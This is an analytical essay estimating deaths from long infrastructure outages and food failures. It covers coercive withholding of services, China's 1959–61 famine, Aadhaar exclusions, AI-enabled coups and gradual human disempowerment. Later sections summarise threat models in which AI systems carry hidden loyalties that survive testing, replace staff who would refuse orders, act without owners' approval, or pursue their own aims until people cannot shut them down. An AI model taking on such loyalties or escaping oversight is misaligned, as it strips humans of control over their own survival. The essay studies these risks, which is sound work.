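The New York figures allow a rough estimate for the whole world. United Nations population estimates imply about 170,000 deaths on an ordinary day. If every country had New York's 28 per cent increase for a week, the extra deaths would be:

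170,000 × 0.28 × 7 ≈ 333,000

A rise of 12 to 41 per cent, the range for non-accidental deaths in New York, would mean roughly 140,000 to 490,000 extra deaths. Spain's smaller rise of just under 5 per cent would mean about 57,000.

These figures could be too high, because New York is unusually dependent on lifts, pumps and air conditioning, the blackout came on a hot day, and hundreds of millions of people elsewhere have no electricity. But they could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the seventh day without services is no worse than the first, which is very unlikely. New York's water tanks, hospital generators and pharmacies still had supplies when the power returned, and the rest of the country could have sent more.

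Texas nursing homes provide some evidence of what happens when services fail together. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-term residents of 1,174 homes and compared how weekly death rates changed after the storm in homes that lost power, water, both or neither. In homes that lost both, the weekly death rate rose by 0.60 percentage points relative to homes that lost neither, roughly doubling the usual rate of around 0.5 per cent. Homes that lost only power or only water had no statistically significant increase.

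This makes sense because each service can partly make up for the loss of the other. Staff with electricity can boil unsafe water, and staff with clean water can keep residents washed and hydrated during a power cut. The estimate for homes that lost both is very uncertain, with a range of 0.04 to 1.16 points. Losing power alone can also kill. In Florida, nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma had about 25 per cent more deaths in the first week than homes that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

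The death toll depends heavily on how quickly the harm grows. If daily deaths stayed 28 per cent above normal, a worldwide outage would kill about 1.3 million people in four weeks and 2.7 million in eight. If the increase started at 28 per cent and doubled every week, the totals would be 5 million and 85 million. Nobody has measured the growth rate, and it would surely change over time. Sharp jumps seem most likely in the first week or two, as tanks, batteries and fuel run out, and again when food runs out.

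Water would probably run short before food. A person can live for weeks without food but only about three days without water. At three litres per person, a city of ten million needs at least 30,000 tonnes of drinking water a day, which would fill 1,200 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each. The city could survive on about 5,700 tonnes of grain a day, which would fill fewer than 230 lorries. Emergency services could perhaps keep a large city fed by road, but if the pumps failed and local water was unsafe, many people would have to leave.

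### Food without electricity and industry

If electricity and industry failed worldwide for a year or more, farmers would lose most of their fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and spare parts. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers et al., 2024) estimates the effect on yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. It uses a statistical model of yields around the world to measure how they vary with inputs such as fertiliser and machinery, then recalculates them with those inputs reduced.

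In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed existing stocks. Once the stocks ran out, the loss was 35 to 48 per cent. Some places in Europe, the Americas and Asia lost up to 75 per cent, while most African countries lost less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs. The model is based on differences between places that farm differently today, so it may not capture what happens when farmers who have always used tractors suddenly have none. It also excludes losses after the harvest, which could be large without refrigeration or transport.

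*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016), an earlier paper by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, assumed a worse loss of about 60 per cent of agricultural output. It still concluded that feeding everyone was technically possible, through measures such as planting more land and eating crops now used for animal feed and biofuel.

People eat only about 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly, according to Cassidy and colleagues' *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (2013). About 36 per cent goes to animals, which return only a small fraction of it as meat, milk and eggs, and the rest becomes fuel and other products. A harvest 45 per cent smaller would therefore match what people eat directly today, provided that none of it went to animals or fuel.

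Stored cereals would help feed people before the first poor harvest. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that world cereal stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's use. That is nearly four months of normal use, or perhaps eight months if people stopped feeding cereals to animals. But China holds around half of these stocks, and a government that expected a famine might refuse to export any.

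Famine could therefore begin while the world still had enough food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled a severe worldwide loss of infrastructure and found that most countries would lose between a quarter and half of their imports of major crops. Countries that import most of their food would suffer first, as would people who couldn't afford it. Cole and colleagues' hopeful result depends on governments slaughtering animals early, rationing food and moving it long distances, all without working communications or normal fuel supplies.

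Hunger could also lead to disorder, though the evidence on this is thin. Cowan and colleagues' records for Puerto Rico include 416 homicides in the six months after the hurricane, 34 more than in the same period a year earlier. Those 34 made up about 2 per cent of the rise in recorded deaths. But food and fuel kept arriving from the US mainland, so this doesn't establish what people would do if none came.

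### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

In American debates about the grid, people often cite a far larger estimate, that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year of a national blackout. They usually attribute it to the commission that Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attacks. An EMP is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area.

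The figure came from *One Second After*, a then unpublished novel by William Forstchen in which 90 per cent of Americans die in the year after an EMP attack. At a hearing in July 2008, the Republican congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the book and asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, how realistic it was. Graham thought the figure was in the right range, because the country could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a mostly rural economy. The commission's main report on infrastructure, published that year, warned that many people might die but gave no such percentage. Graham and Peter Pry, the commission's former chief of staff, used the 90 per cent figure again in written testimony in 2017.

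Graham's figure of 30 million seems too low. The United States had 76 million people in 1900, when hardly any homes had electricity, and 123 million in 1930, when about nine in ten farms still had no grid electricity. Today's farmland also produces far more than Americans eat, since most of the maize crop becomes animal feed or fuel. But people in 1900 had horses, wells, coal stoves and the skills to use them, and a country that lost its electricity overnight would not have time to regain these before its food ran out.

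The measured death tolls are also far lower. Kishore and colleagues' estimate for Puerto Rico is equivalent to about 0.14 per cent of the population dying in 102 days, or 0.5 per cent a year. A blackout would have to be about 180 times as deadly to kill 90 per cent of people in a year. Puerto Rico had outside help throughout, so the death rate could be higher in a country without it, but a claim that it would be 180 times higher needs a detailed argument.

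Experts also disagree about whether an EMP could cut power nationwide for a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that one explosion could black out a region of several states but would probably damage few of the large transformers that take longest to replace. Critics replied that the institute had assumed weaker pulses than an enemy could produce. Even if a nationwide blackout did last a year, the 90 per cent figure would still be a guess about what people would do during that time.

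### How long and how widespread an outage would have to be

A failure need not be global to kill thousands of people. Puerto Rico, with a little over three million people, reached that level in an outage that lasted months. A large country could reach it much sooner. About 8,400 Americans die on an ordinary day, so if deaths across the United States rose by 28 per cent for a week, as they did in New York, around 16,000 more people would die.

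Millions of deaths would probably require an outage of weeks or months across several large countries at once. If the whole world suffered the death rate that Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found in Puerto Rico, about 7 million people would die. The real number would probably be higher, because Puerto Ricans got outside help that would not be available at the same level if every country needed it. Millions could also die within a couple of weeks if many large cities lost all safe water and people could neither leave nor get deliveries.

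Billions of people would die only if electricity and industry stayed down across most of the world long enough to ruin at least one harvest, and probably several. Governments would also have to fail to ration food, because a harvest half the usual size could still feed most people. No recorded outage has come close to this, so the estimates rely on models of crops and trade and on assumptions about how people would behave.

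Even a permanent loss of electricity would not by itself cause extinction. In 1800, about a billion people lived without power grids or synthetic fertiliser. The International Energy Agency estimates that roughly 700 million people still live without electricity. Many of them grow much of their own food, though an outage would still hurt them by cutting off the medicines, tools and grain they buy from elsewhere. To kill all of them, something else would have to destroy their crops, infect them or hunt them down.

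## How a few people in control could cause mass deaths

People can die for lack of a service even when the service works. Whoever controls it may withhold it as a weapon, enforce a disastrous policy that nobody else can correct, or apply automated rules that shut people out with no way to appeal. All three have killed people without AI. The first two have killed on an enormous scale, while few deaths have so far been linked to automated exclusion.

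### Withholding a service as a weapon

Digital suppliers have cut off customers for political reasons several times in recent years. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost an Amazon account, a working credit card and Microsoft-hosted email after the US government sanctioned her in 2025, according to Whittaker's *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (2026). In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, apparently because of European sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

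In 2022, Ukrainian troops lost their Starlink satellite internet along part of the front during a counter-offensive. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who controls Starlink's owner SpaceX, had ordered the cut. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

A much broader cut-off followed in June 2026, when the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide, which cut off Americans too, as reported in Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). European and Canadian leaders worried that American rules could suddenly halt their countries' projects, according to Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026).

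A supplier can also cut off a customer by mistake. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, said that Google Cloud caused a major outage in 2026 by wrongly suspending its account (Hale, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). A supplier could cut off a customer on purpose in the same way.

Apart from Starlink, the services these customers lost were mostly email, accounts and AI models, and hardly anyone would die within weeks of losing those. Older ways of withholding necessities have been far deadlier. The German siege of Leningrad from 1941 to 1944 killed roughly 800,000 civilians, mostly through hunger. During the civil war that began in 2020, most of Ethiopia's Tigray region, home to about six million people, went without electricity, banking and phone services for long periods, and little aid got in. Estimates of civilian deaths run into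 the hundreds of thousands, many from hunger and lack of health care, but there is no reliable count. Ethiopia's government denied using hunger as a weapon.

In both places, soldiers kept supplies from getting in. Someone who controlled a city's pumps through software could stop them without soldiers, but engineers might restart them by hand and neighbours might send water tankers. Withholding supplies through AI would therefore kill large numbers of people only if such workarounds were already impossible or the controller could block them. Someone who also controlled payments, transport and communications could block many of them. Software could also cut off one district or ethnic group and leave everyone else's services running, so fewer people would have a reason to object.

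Using this power drives other customers to look for new suppliers. In July 2026 the US government told its diplomats to counter claims that it could switch off AI models overnight, according to TechCentral's *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* (2026), so it evidently thought the reputation was harmful. If a threat works, the service stays on, so most attempts at coercion would probably stop short of a long cut-off. This is much less reassuring in a war, when the controller may want the other side to collapse.

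### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments worry about the power of suppliers too. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February and March 2026, the government declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

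The government argued that the military could not rely on a company that might cut off its models at any time because of its views on AI safety. Anthropic replied that it could not control its models once they were deployed, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Both could be right, because Anthropic may be unable to shut off a copy running on military computers, but any limits it has trained into that copy remain.

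Those limits mattered to the D.C. Circuit appeals court, which ruled for the government two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas. The refusals and the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

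The case depended on a 2018 law about people who might "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, which represents technology companies and so has an interest in the outcome, shares her concern.

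In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic, and in her order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) she called the record behind the government's actions "slim". The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case it had lost.

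The appeals court accepted that a supplier's influence over a deployed model can be a security risk even if the supplier is open about it and means well, though it did not find that Anthropic had switched off a military system or planned to. A foreign hospital or water company that relied on the same model would have the same reason to worry about the supplier, and would also have to worry about the supplier's government.

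Taking the limits out of a model moves the final say over its use from the supplier to the customer, in this case a military, so control remains concentrated. The appeals court's majority thought the final say belonged there, and wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

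### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

China's famine between 1959 and 1961 is the deadliest example of an uncorrected policy. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, according to Meng, Qian and Yared's *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015). By the time the famine began, the central government controlled how people grew, distributed and ate food. It had banned private grain stores and private trade, fed peasants in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving away. When a kitchen ran out, families had almost no other food.

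The best-known explanation for the famine is that local leaders reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the central government took grain based on those reports. The government itself gave this explanation, which put the blame on local leaders rather than itself. Officials did exaggerate, but Meng and colleagues describe a mechanism that could have starved villages even if every official had reported honestly.

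Meng and colleagues calculated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed an average of 804 calories a day to avoid mass deaths, a low figure because it includes children and the elderly, and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. The countryside as a whole therefore had enough food to prevent the famine, and people died because the food was spread so unevenly.

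Deaths were also higher in regions that produced more food per person, a pattern found only in the famine years. Meng and colleagues trace it to how the state set its quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance from past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Their argument is easier to follow with two imaginary villages of equal size, where 100 units of grain are enough to keep people working and 43 are enough to keep them alive:

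| | Productive village | Poor village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 120 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 300 | 20 |
| Actual harvest, 15% below expectations | 340 | 102 |
| Left to eat | 40 | 82 |

The productive village starves and the poor one survives, although an even split would have left each with 61 units, enough to keep both alive. If the state had recalculated its quotas after the harvest, it could have left each village 100 units and taken 242 instead of 320, and the cities and export customers would have borne the shortage. The state takes a larger share in this example than it did in reality, where its share peaked at almost 30 per cent of national output, but the 15 per cent fall in the harvest matches the real drop in production per person in 1959.

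By a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths to this mechanism, or between 5 and 19 million people, given the range of estimates for the total. Because falsification was widespread in this period, Meng and colleagues also estimated harvests from weather, land and population, and used the number of survivors in the 1990 census to check where the famine had been worst. They found the same pattern. Kung and Chen had earlier attributed about 16 per cent of the deaths to the political radicalism of provincial leaders, so both explanations can be partly true.

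The policy lasted because criticising it was dangerous. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised doubts about the economic campaign. Mao Zedong dismissed him and began a purge of officials suspected of similar views. The government did not start to respond systematically until the summer of 1960, by which time a large share of the victims had already died.

AI would remove one cause of this disaster. Meng and colleagues partly attribute the rigid quotas to poor communication and a weak state. A government with satellite images and daily reports from every grain store could cut a quota within days. But better information would not help people whose rulers knew about the hunger and still put cities and exports first.

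AI could also enforce a bad policy more thoroughly. Some people survived the famine because peasants illegally ate unripe crops and traded food on the black market, and officials sometimes let them. An automated system that tracked every sack of grain and every payment would make this much harder.

### Amartya Sen on famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers tell the government about hunger that its own officials may be hiding, and elections give it a reason to act. Sen mainly compared China with India, which had repeated famines under British rule but has had none on the scale of China's since independence in 1947.

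Critics have challenged Sen's claim by pointing to smaller disasters under elected governments. The political scientist Olivier Rubin cited Bihar in India in 1966 and 1967, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Far fewer people died in these disasters than in China, so whether they count against Sen depends on what qualifies as a famine. Democracies also tend to be richer and to have fewer civil wars, which makes it hard to tell how much democracy itself prevents famine.

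Sen never claimed that a free press prevents every kind of mass death. He and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India would have had nearly four million fewer deaths a year if its ordinary death rate had been as low as China's. At that rate, ordinary poverty and poor health care killed as many people in India every eight years as the famine had killed in China. Newspapers and voters respond more strongly to a sudden disaster than to a constant one.

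Voters also mainly protect themselves. About a million people died in Ireland's famine of the 1840s while London had an elected parliament and a lively press, because most people with influence over the government were not starving. Similarly, if a company or government in one country controlled another country's water and electricity, even free voters and newspapers in the first country might pay little attention to people in the second who had lost these services.

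### Exclusion through automated rules

India's public distribution system provides cheap grain to about 800 million people. In 2016 and 2017 the state of Jharkhand began requiring people to prove their identity with a fingerprint before they could collect their grain. A device in the shop checked the print against Aadhaar, the national database that gives each resident a 12-digit number. The state also cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to an Aadhaar number. Drèze and co-authors report in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Ideas for India) that the state's own figures for cancelled cards ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

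Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died on 28 September 2017 after going hungry for a long time. The state had cancelled her family's ration card. Officials blamed malaria, but her family and local activists denied this. Right to Food Campaign activists attributed about two dozen deaths in 2017 and 2018 to problems with Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system. They investigated mostly by interviewing relatives, so their count could include people who would have died anyway and miss deaths that nobody reported.

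Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the fingerprint requirement in a randomised study covering about 15 million people. Of 132 sub-districts in Jharkhand, 87 were randomly chosen to get the requirement first, and the other 45 got it later. The researchers then surveyed households on how much grain they had received and compared this with how much the state had sent.

On average, the requirement did not reduce theft, and it made collecting grain slightly more costly. Households that had not linked their cards to Aadhaar before the study lost about 10 per cent of the value of their rations. These households tended to be poorer, less educated and from lower castes, so they were less able to buy food elsewhere.

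A second reform, begun in July 2017, did more damage. The state used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and sent less to shops with grain unaccounted for. Many shopkeepers had already sold the missing grain. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people in the 87 sub-districts, 13 per cent of those entitled to rations, received nothing, and the state abandoned the reform within four months. Muralidharan and colleagues found that theft fell during this period. Drèze and co-authors agree, but think the state was briefly recovering grain stolen earlier, and that cardholders bore about half the loss.

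The study did not measure deaths, so it doesn't show that failed identity checks killed anyone. The random comparison covers only the fingerprint requirement. The researchers assessed the second reform by comparing periods before and after it, so other changes could have affected the result. A ration of 5 kilograms a month supplies only about 600 calories a day. Most people who lost it presumably had some other food, which helps explain why so many could lose their rations without a famine.

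The state did this with a database and a simple rule, without advanced AI, and did not tell people that it had cancelled their cards or why. Previously, a shopkeeper who knew a widow with worn fingerprints could give her the grain anyway. Once the state began deducting undocumented grain from the next delivery, the shopkeeper would have borne the loss. An earlier experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues in Andhra Pradesh suggests that having a fallback matters more than the technology. Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric cards for wages and pensions but kept paying people who didn't have them, and theft fell without any sign that genuine recipients lost out.

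Exclusion becomes much more dangerous if several services rely on the same check. Suppose food, water, health care, payments and transport each wrongly reject 1 per cent of people. If the checks are independent, the chance that one person loses all five is 1 in 10 billion. If all five use the same identity record, 1 per cent of people lose all five at once, or about 14 million people in a country the size of India. Most of them would die only if officials ignored their protests for weeks and nobody had both the authority and the wish to correct the record.

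### How AI could replace the people whom a ruler needs

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Cutting off a city's electricity has usually required engineers to cooperate, some of whom might have family there.

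AI could remove this protection, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might seize power without persuading many people to join it. Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems built to obey that person, and these would follow orders that human staff would refuse.
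- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helped to build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which might survive testing and spread to any later systems they helped to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a leading AI company or in government could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or weapons design.

To reduce these dangers, they propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect the systems for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. The dispute over Claude shows how difficult the first remedy could be. If a model refuses some government orders, its developer gains influence over the government, but a model that obeys every order the government considers lawful replaces people who might have objected.

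How soon any of this could happen depends mostly on when robots can take over physical work. AI can already write plans and software, but people still repair power lines, drive most lorries and guard most buildings. A group that seized a government's computers would still need many of these workers to cooperate, so strikes and sabotage could stop it.

### Why seized power need not lead to mass deaths

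Most people who seize power don't go on to kill millions. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 227 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and only a few led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Even a cruel ruler usually wants a working country, but a group with total control can have other priorities. The Khmer Rouge won Cambodia's civil war in 1975, emptied the cities and ran the country as a collective farm. Within four years, execution, hunger, overwork and disease had killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a quarter of the population.

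A seizure of power would lead to mass deaths only if there were a further cause, such as a war, a plan to destroy a group of people, a disastrous policy or indifference. Few accounts of AI-enabled coups explain why the new rulers would want so many people dead. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this kind of missing step.

The danger may be greater than past coups suggest. Past rulers depended on soldiers, workers and taxpayers, which gave them a reason to keep people alive, and a ruler with capable AI might need far fewer of them. Such a ruler could also stay in power much longer, leaving more time for a disastrous policy. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter added that a person who seized power this way would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, so an AI with its own aims could take over more easily.

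Concentrated power could contribute to a catastrophe even without a coup. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a scenario in which no single actor comes to dominate the world, but concentrated wealth and power, disinformation, cyberattacks and easier access to weapons make one another worse until they add up to a catastrophe. For example, false news about a water shortage could lead a government to cut supplies to the wrong region, and a cyberattack could stop it from discovering the mistake. Bales argues only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study.

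### Central authority in emergencies

Central control can also save lives. China's famine ended in 1961 when the central government, which had taken grain from the countryside, sent large amounts back. It used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported, which no village could have done. In the Indian state of Odisha, a cyclone killed about 10,000 people in 1999. Before another very severe cyclone in 2013, the state government evacuated around a million people, and fewer than 50 died. Better forecasts helped, but the evacuation also required someone with the authority to order it and provide the buses and shelters.

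A country that gave no one the power to move food or electricity between regions would probably lose more lives to ordinary disasters than it saved by preventing abuse. AI could make that power more useful by finding the people most at risk and sending them help first. China and Odisha differ mainly in the consequences leaders faced for bad decisions. Odisha's government had to face newspapers, courts and an election a few months later. Emergency powers that expire unless a parliament renews them keep much of the benefit and give legislators a chance to end a mistake.

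### Spreading control more widely

Breaking up control can create a different danger, because wider access to powerful AI gives more people the chance to misuse it. Bales warns that AI models could help more states and terrorist groups to develop biological weapons, and that more laboratories holding dangerous agents would also mean more accidental leaks. Suppose one government controls a dangerous model and has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year. If a million people had the model instead, and each had only a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one would do so is:

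1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

In most cases, a government could probably do far more harm than one person, so the arrangement where harm is more likely isn't necessarily the one that would kill more people. Biological weapons are an exception, because a disease can spread and do far more harm than its maker could alone.

This objection applies to knowledge that can kill at a distance, but much less to local control of essential services. A town that runs its own pumps can't use them to harm people on another continent. Governments could restrict access to AI models that help with biological weapons and still let thousands of separate water companies keep their own controls, staff and spare parts.

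## How gradual loss of human influence could end in deaths

Spreading control widely does not guarantee that institutions will go on serving people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that thousands of separate companies and governments, each with good reasons to replace staff with AI, could together leave people with no say over what keeps them alive. The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests fairly well on the whole.
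2. Several things keep them doing so, including votes, consumers' spending and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for important roles, partly because it can pursue its instructions more ruthlessly, and this would make the systems serve people even less.
5. When one system stops serving people, others may follow, as when powerful companies sway governments.
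6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

The first five claims are about influence, so the sixth, which is about survival, needs a further explanation of how losing influence would lead to people's deaths.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need them. A mining company that let its miners starve would soon have no coal, so it has a reason to feed them even if they can't vote. *Position*, a version of the paper for a 2025 machine-learning conference, argues that AI can weaken both kinds of influence.

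People's political influence depends partly on their economic role. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a government funded by its citizens' taxes loses money when they are too ill to work. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, people could still vote, but they would have fewer practical ways to make a government respect the result.

In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that ordinary delegation is neither, because people who hand over decisions usually keep the power to change the rules.

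Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that AI will control an ever larger share of real resources, and he thinks people would be unlikely to survive this for long. But a small share of a growing total can still be enough to live on, so the argument depends on a mechanism that makes necessities scarce or too expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three.

### Three ways to lose necessities in a growing economy

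AI activity could push the prices of land, energy and raw materials beyond what people can afford. A mild form of this has already happened with electricity. The American grid operator PJM holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent market monitor attributed about 9.3 billion dollars of the cost of the auction for 2025–26, more than 60 per cent, to existing and expected data centres. Households pay part of that through their bills, though higher bills are far less severe than a shortage that kills people.

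Land is further from any limit. Suppose data centres need 200 gigawatts by 2030, which is within McKinsey's projection, and solar farms supply all of it at an average of 8 watts per square metre. The farms would cover about 25,000 square kilometres, equal to 0.16 per cent of the world's cropland. If demand then kept growing at about 18 per cent a year, the rate McKinsey's projection implies, the farms would cover as much land as all the world's crops about 39 years later. Few people expect such growth to last that long, and solar panels can go in deserts where nobody farms.

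Supply chains that people need could also become unprofitable and shut down. Suppose a factory makes a medicine for ten million people and has fixed costs of 100 million dollars a year, so each customer has to pay 10 dollars a year to cover them. If half the customers can no longer pay, the rest have to pay 20 dollars each. Some of them will drop out too, and the factory may close even though millions of people would still have paid 10 dollars.

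Something like this already happens with cheap drugs. American pharmacists counted a record 323 drug shortages in early 2024, and low profits are one reason makers of old injectable drugs don't invest in spare capacity. AI would make shortages worse if it gave a factory's owner a more profitable use for the same site and electricity.

Finally, governments could come to need their citizens less, just as a ruler who had seized power with AI would. Even without wishing people harm, they might stop repairing the water mains in districts that no longer contributed anything they needed.

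This third mechanism probably matters most, because a government that still wanted to feed people could prevent deaths from high prices alone by taxing the AI companies, buying food and subsidising the medicine factory.

### When subsistence becomes unaffordable

Suppose a household receives 40,000 dollars a year from wages, savings and benefits, and needs 10,000 dollars' worth of food and energy a year to survive. Total output grows by 10 per cent a year and the household's share of it shrinks by 8 per cent a year, so the household's income still grows by 1.2 per cent a year (1.10 × 0.92 = 1.012). AI companies bid up the price of food and energy by 8 per cent a year. All figures are adjusted for general inflation.

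| Year | Total output (start = 1) | Household's share (start = 100) | Income | Cost of subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 43 | $45,100 | $21,600 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 19 | $50,800 | $46,600 |
| 22 | 8.1 | 16 | $52,000 | $54,400 |

Between years 21 and 22, the household becomes unable to afford subsistence, even though its income is nearly 30 per cent higher than at the start and the economy is about eight times its original size.

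In general, let M be the household's income at the start and C the cost of subsistence. Let g be the growth rate of output, s the rate at which the household's share shrinks and p the rate at which the price of necessities rises. The household runs out of money after t years:

t = ln(M / C) / ln[(1 + p) / ((1 + g)(1 − s))]

This happens only if the price of necessities grows faster than income. If food and energy prices rose by 1 per cent a year instead of 8, the household could afford them indefinitely, even as its share of output shrank towards zero. But if its share shrank by 12 per cent a year, its income would fall, and after about 43 years it could no longer afford necessities even if their price never rose. Poorer households would reach that point much sooner. At the original rates, a household with a starting income of 15,000 dollars would reach it in just over six years.

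The example assumes that trends stay steady for decades and that no government, charity or relative steps in. But real famines have followed the same pattern much faster. Perhaps three million people died in Bengal in 1943 and the years just after. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the province had only slightly less food than usual. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and the price of rice more than quadrupled in about a year and a half. Farm labourers, whose wages had risen far less, could not buy it. Later historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, think Sen underestimated the shortage.

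Bengal is also evidence for implicit influence. Workers in Calcutta's war industries got subsidised rice because their employers and the government needed them to keep working. Rural labourers were less useful to the war effort, and few of them could vote.

### Andrew Critch's production web

The researcher Andrew Critch has described how automated companies could continue this process until humans are extinct. In the main story of his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt software that advises managers and then let it replace the managers, because companies that hold back fall behind. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with one another. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

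Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can easily prove in court that it does harm, and regulators lose track of how it works. Eventually everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

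In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, some banks automate and keep up with the companies, but governments could close the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. All three end the same way because competition to produce more leads to the same result, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Making one company or one AI system safe might therefore change very little.

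Running out of oxygen is the least plausible part of the ending. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning every known reserve of fossil fuel would use up well under 1 per cent of it. People would run short of farmland or clean water long before they ran short of oxygen.

A bigger problem is that the story doesn't explain why a company would keep expanding while food ran out, if its AI managers do what its owners want and the owners need to eat. One possible answer is that each board decides to let its AI act without approval, because asking for it slows the company down. Every board might want the others to require approval again but be unable to arrange it.

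That could explain a lot of harm that nobody wanted. But the boards would have to keep failing to agree even when their own members were about to starve and almost any deal with competitors would be better for them than no deal. Starvation is a more plausible outcome if the AI managers have stopped serving their owners, or if the owners still have plenty and only other people are starving.

### States that live on oil

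No state depends on AI for its income yet, but states that depend on oil offer a comparison. Their governments have less need of citizens' taxes and labour. If that need gives citizens implicit influence, we would expect these governments to take worse care of them. Researchers disagree about whether this happens.

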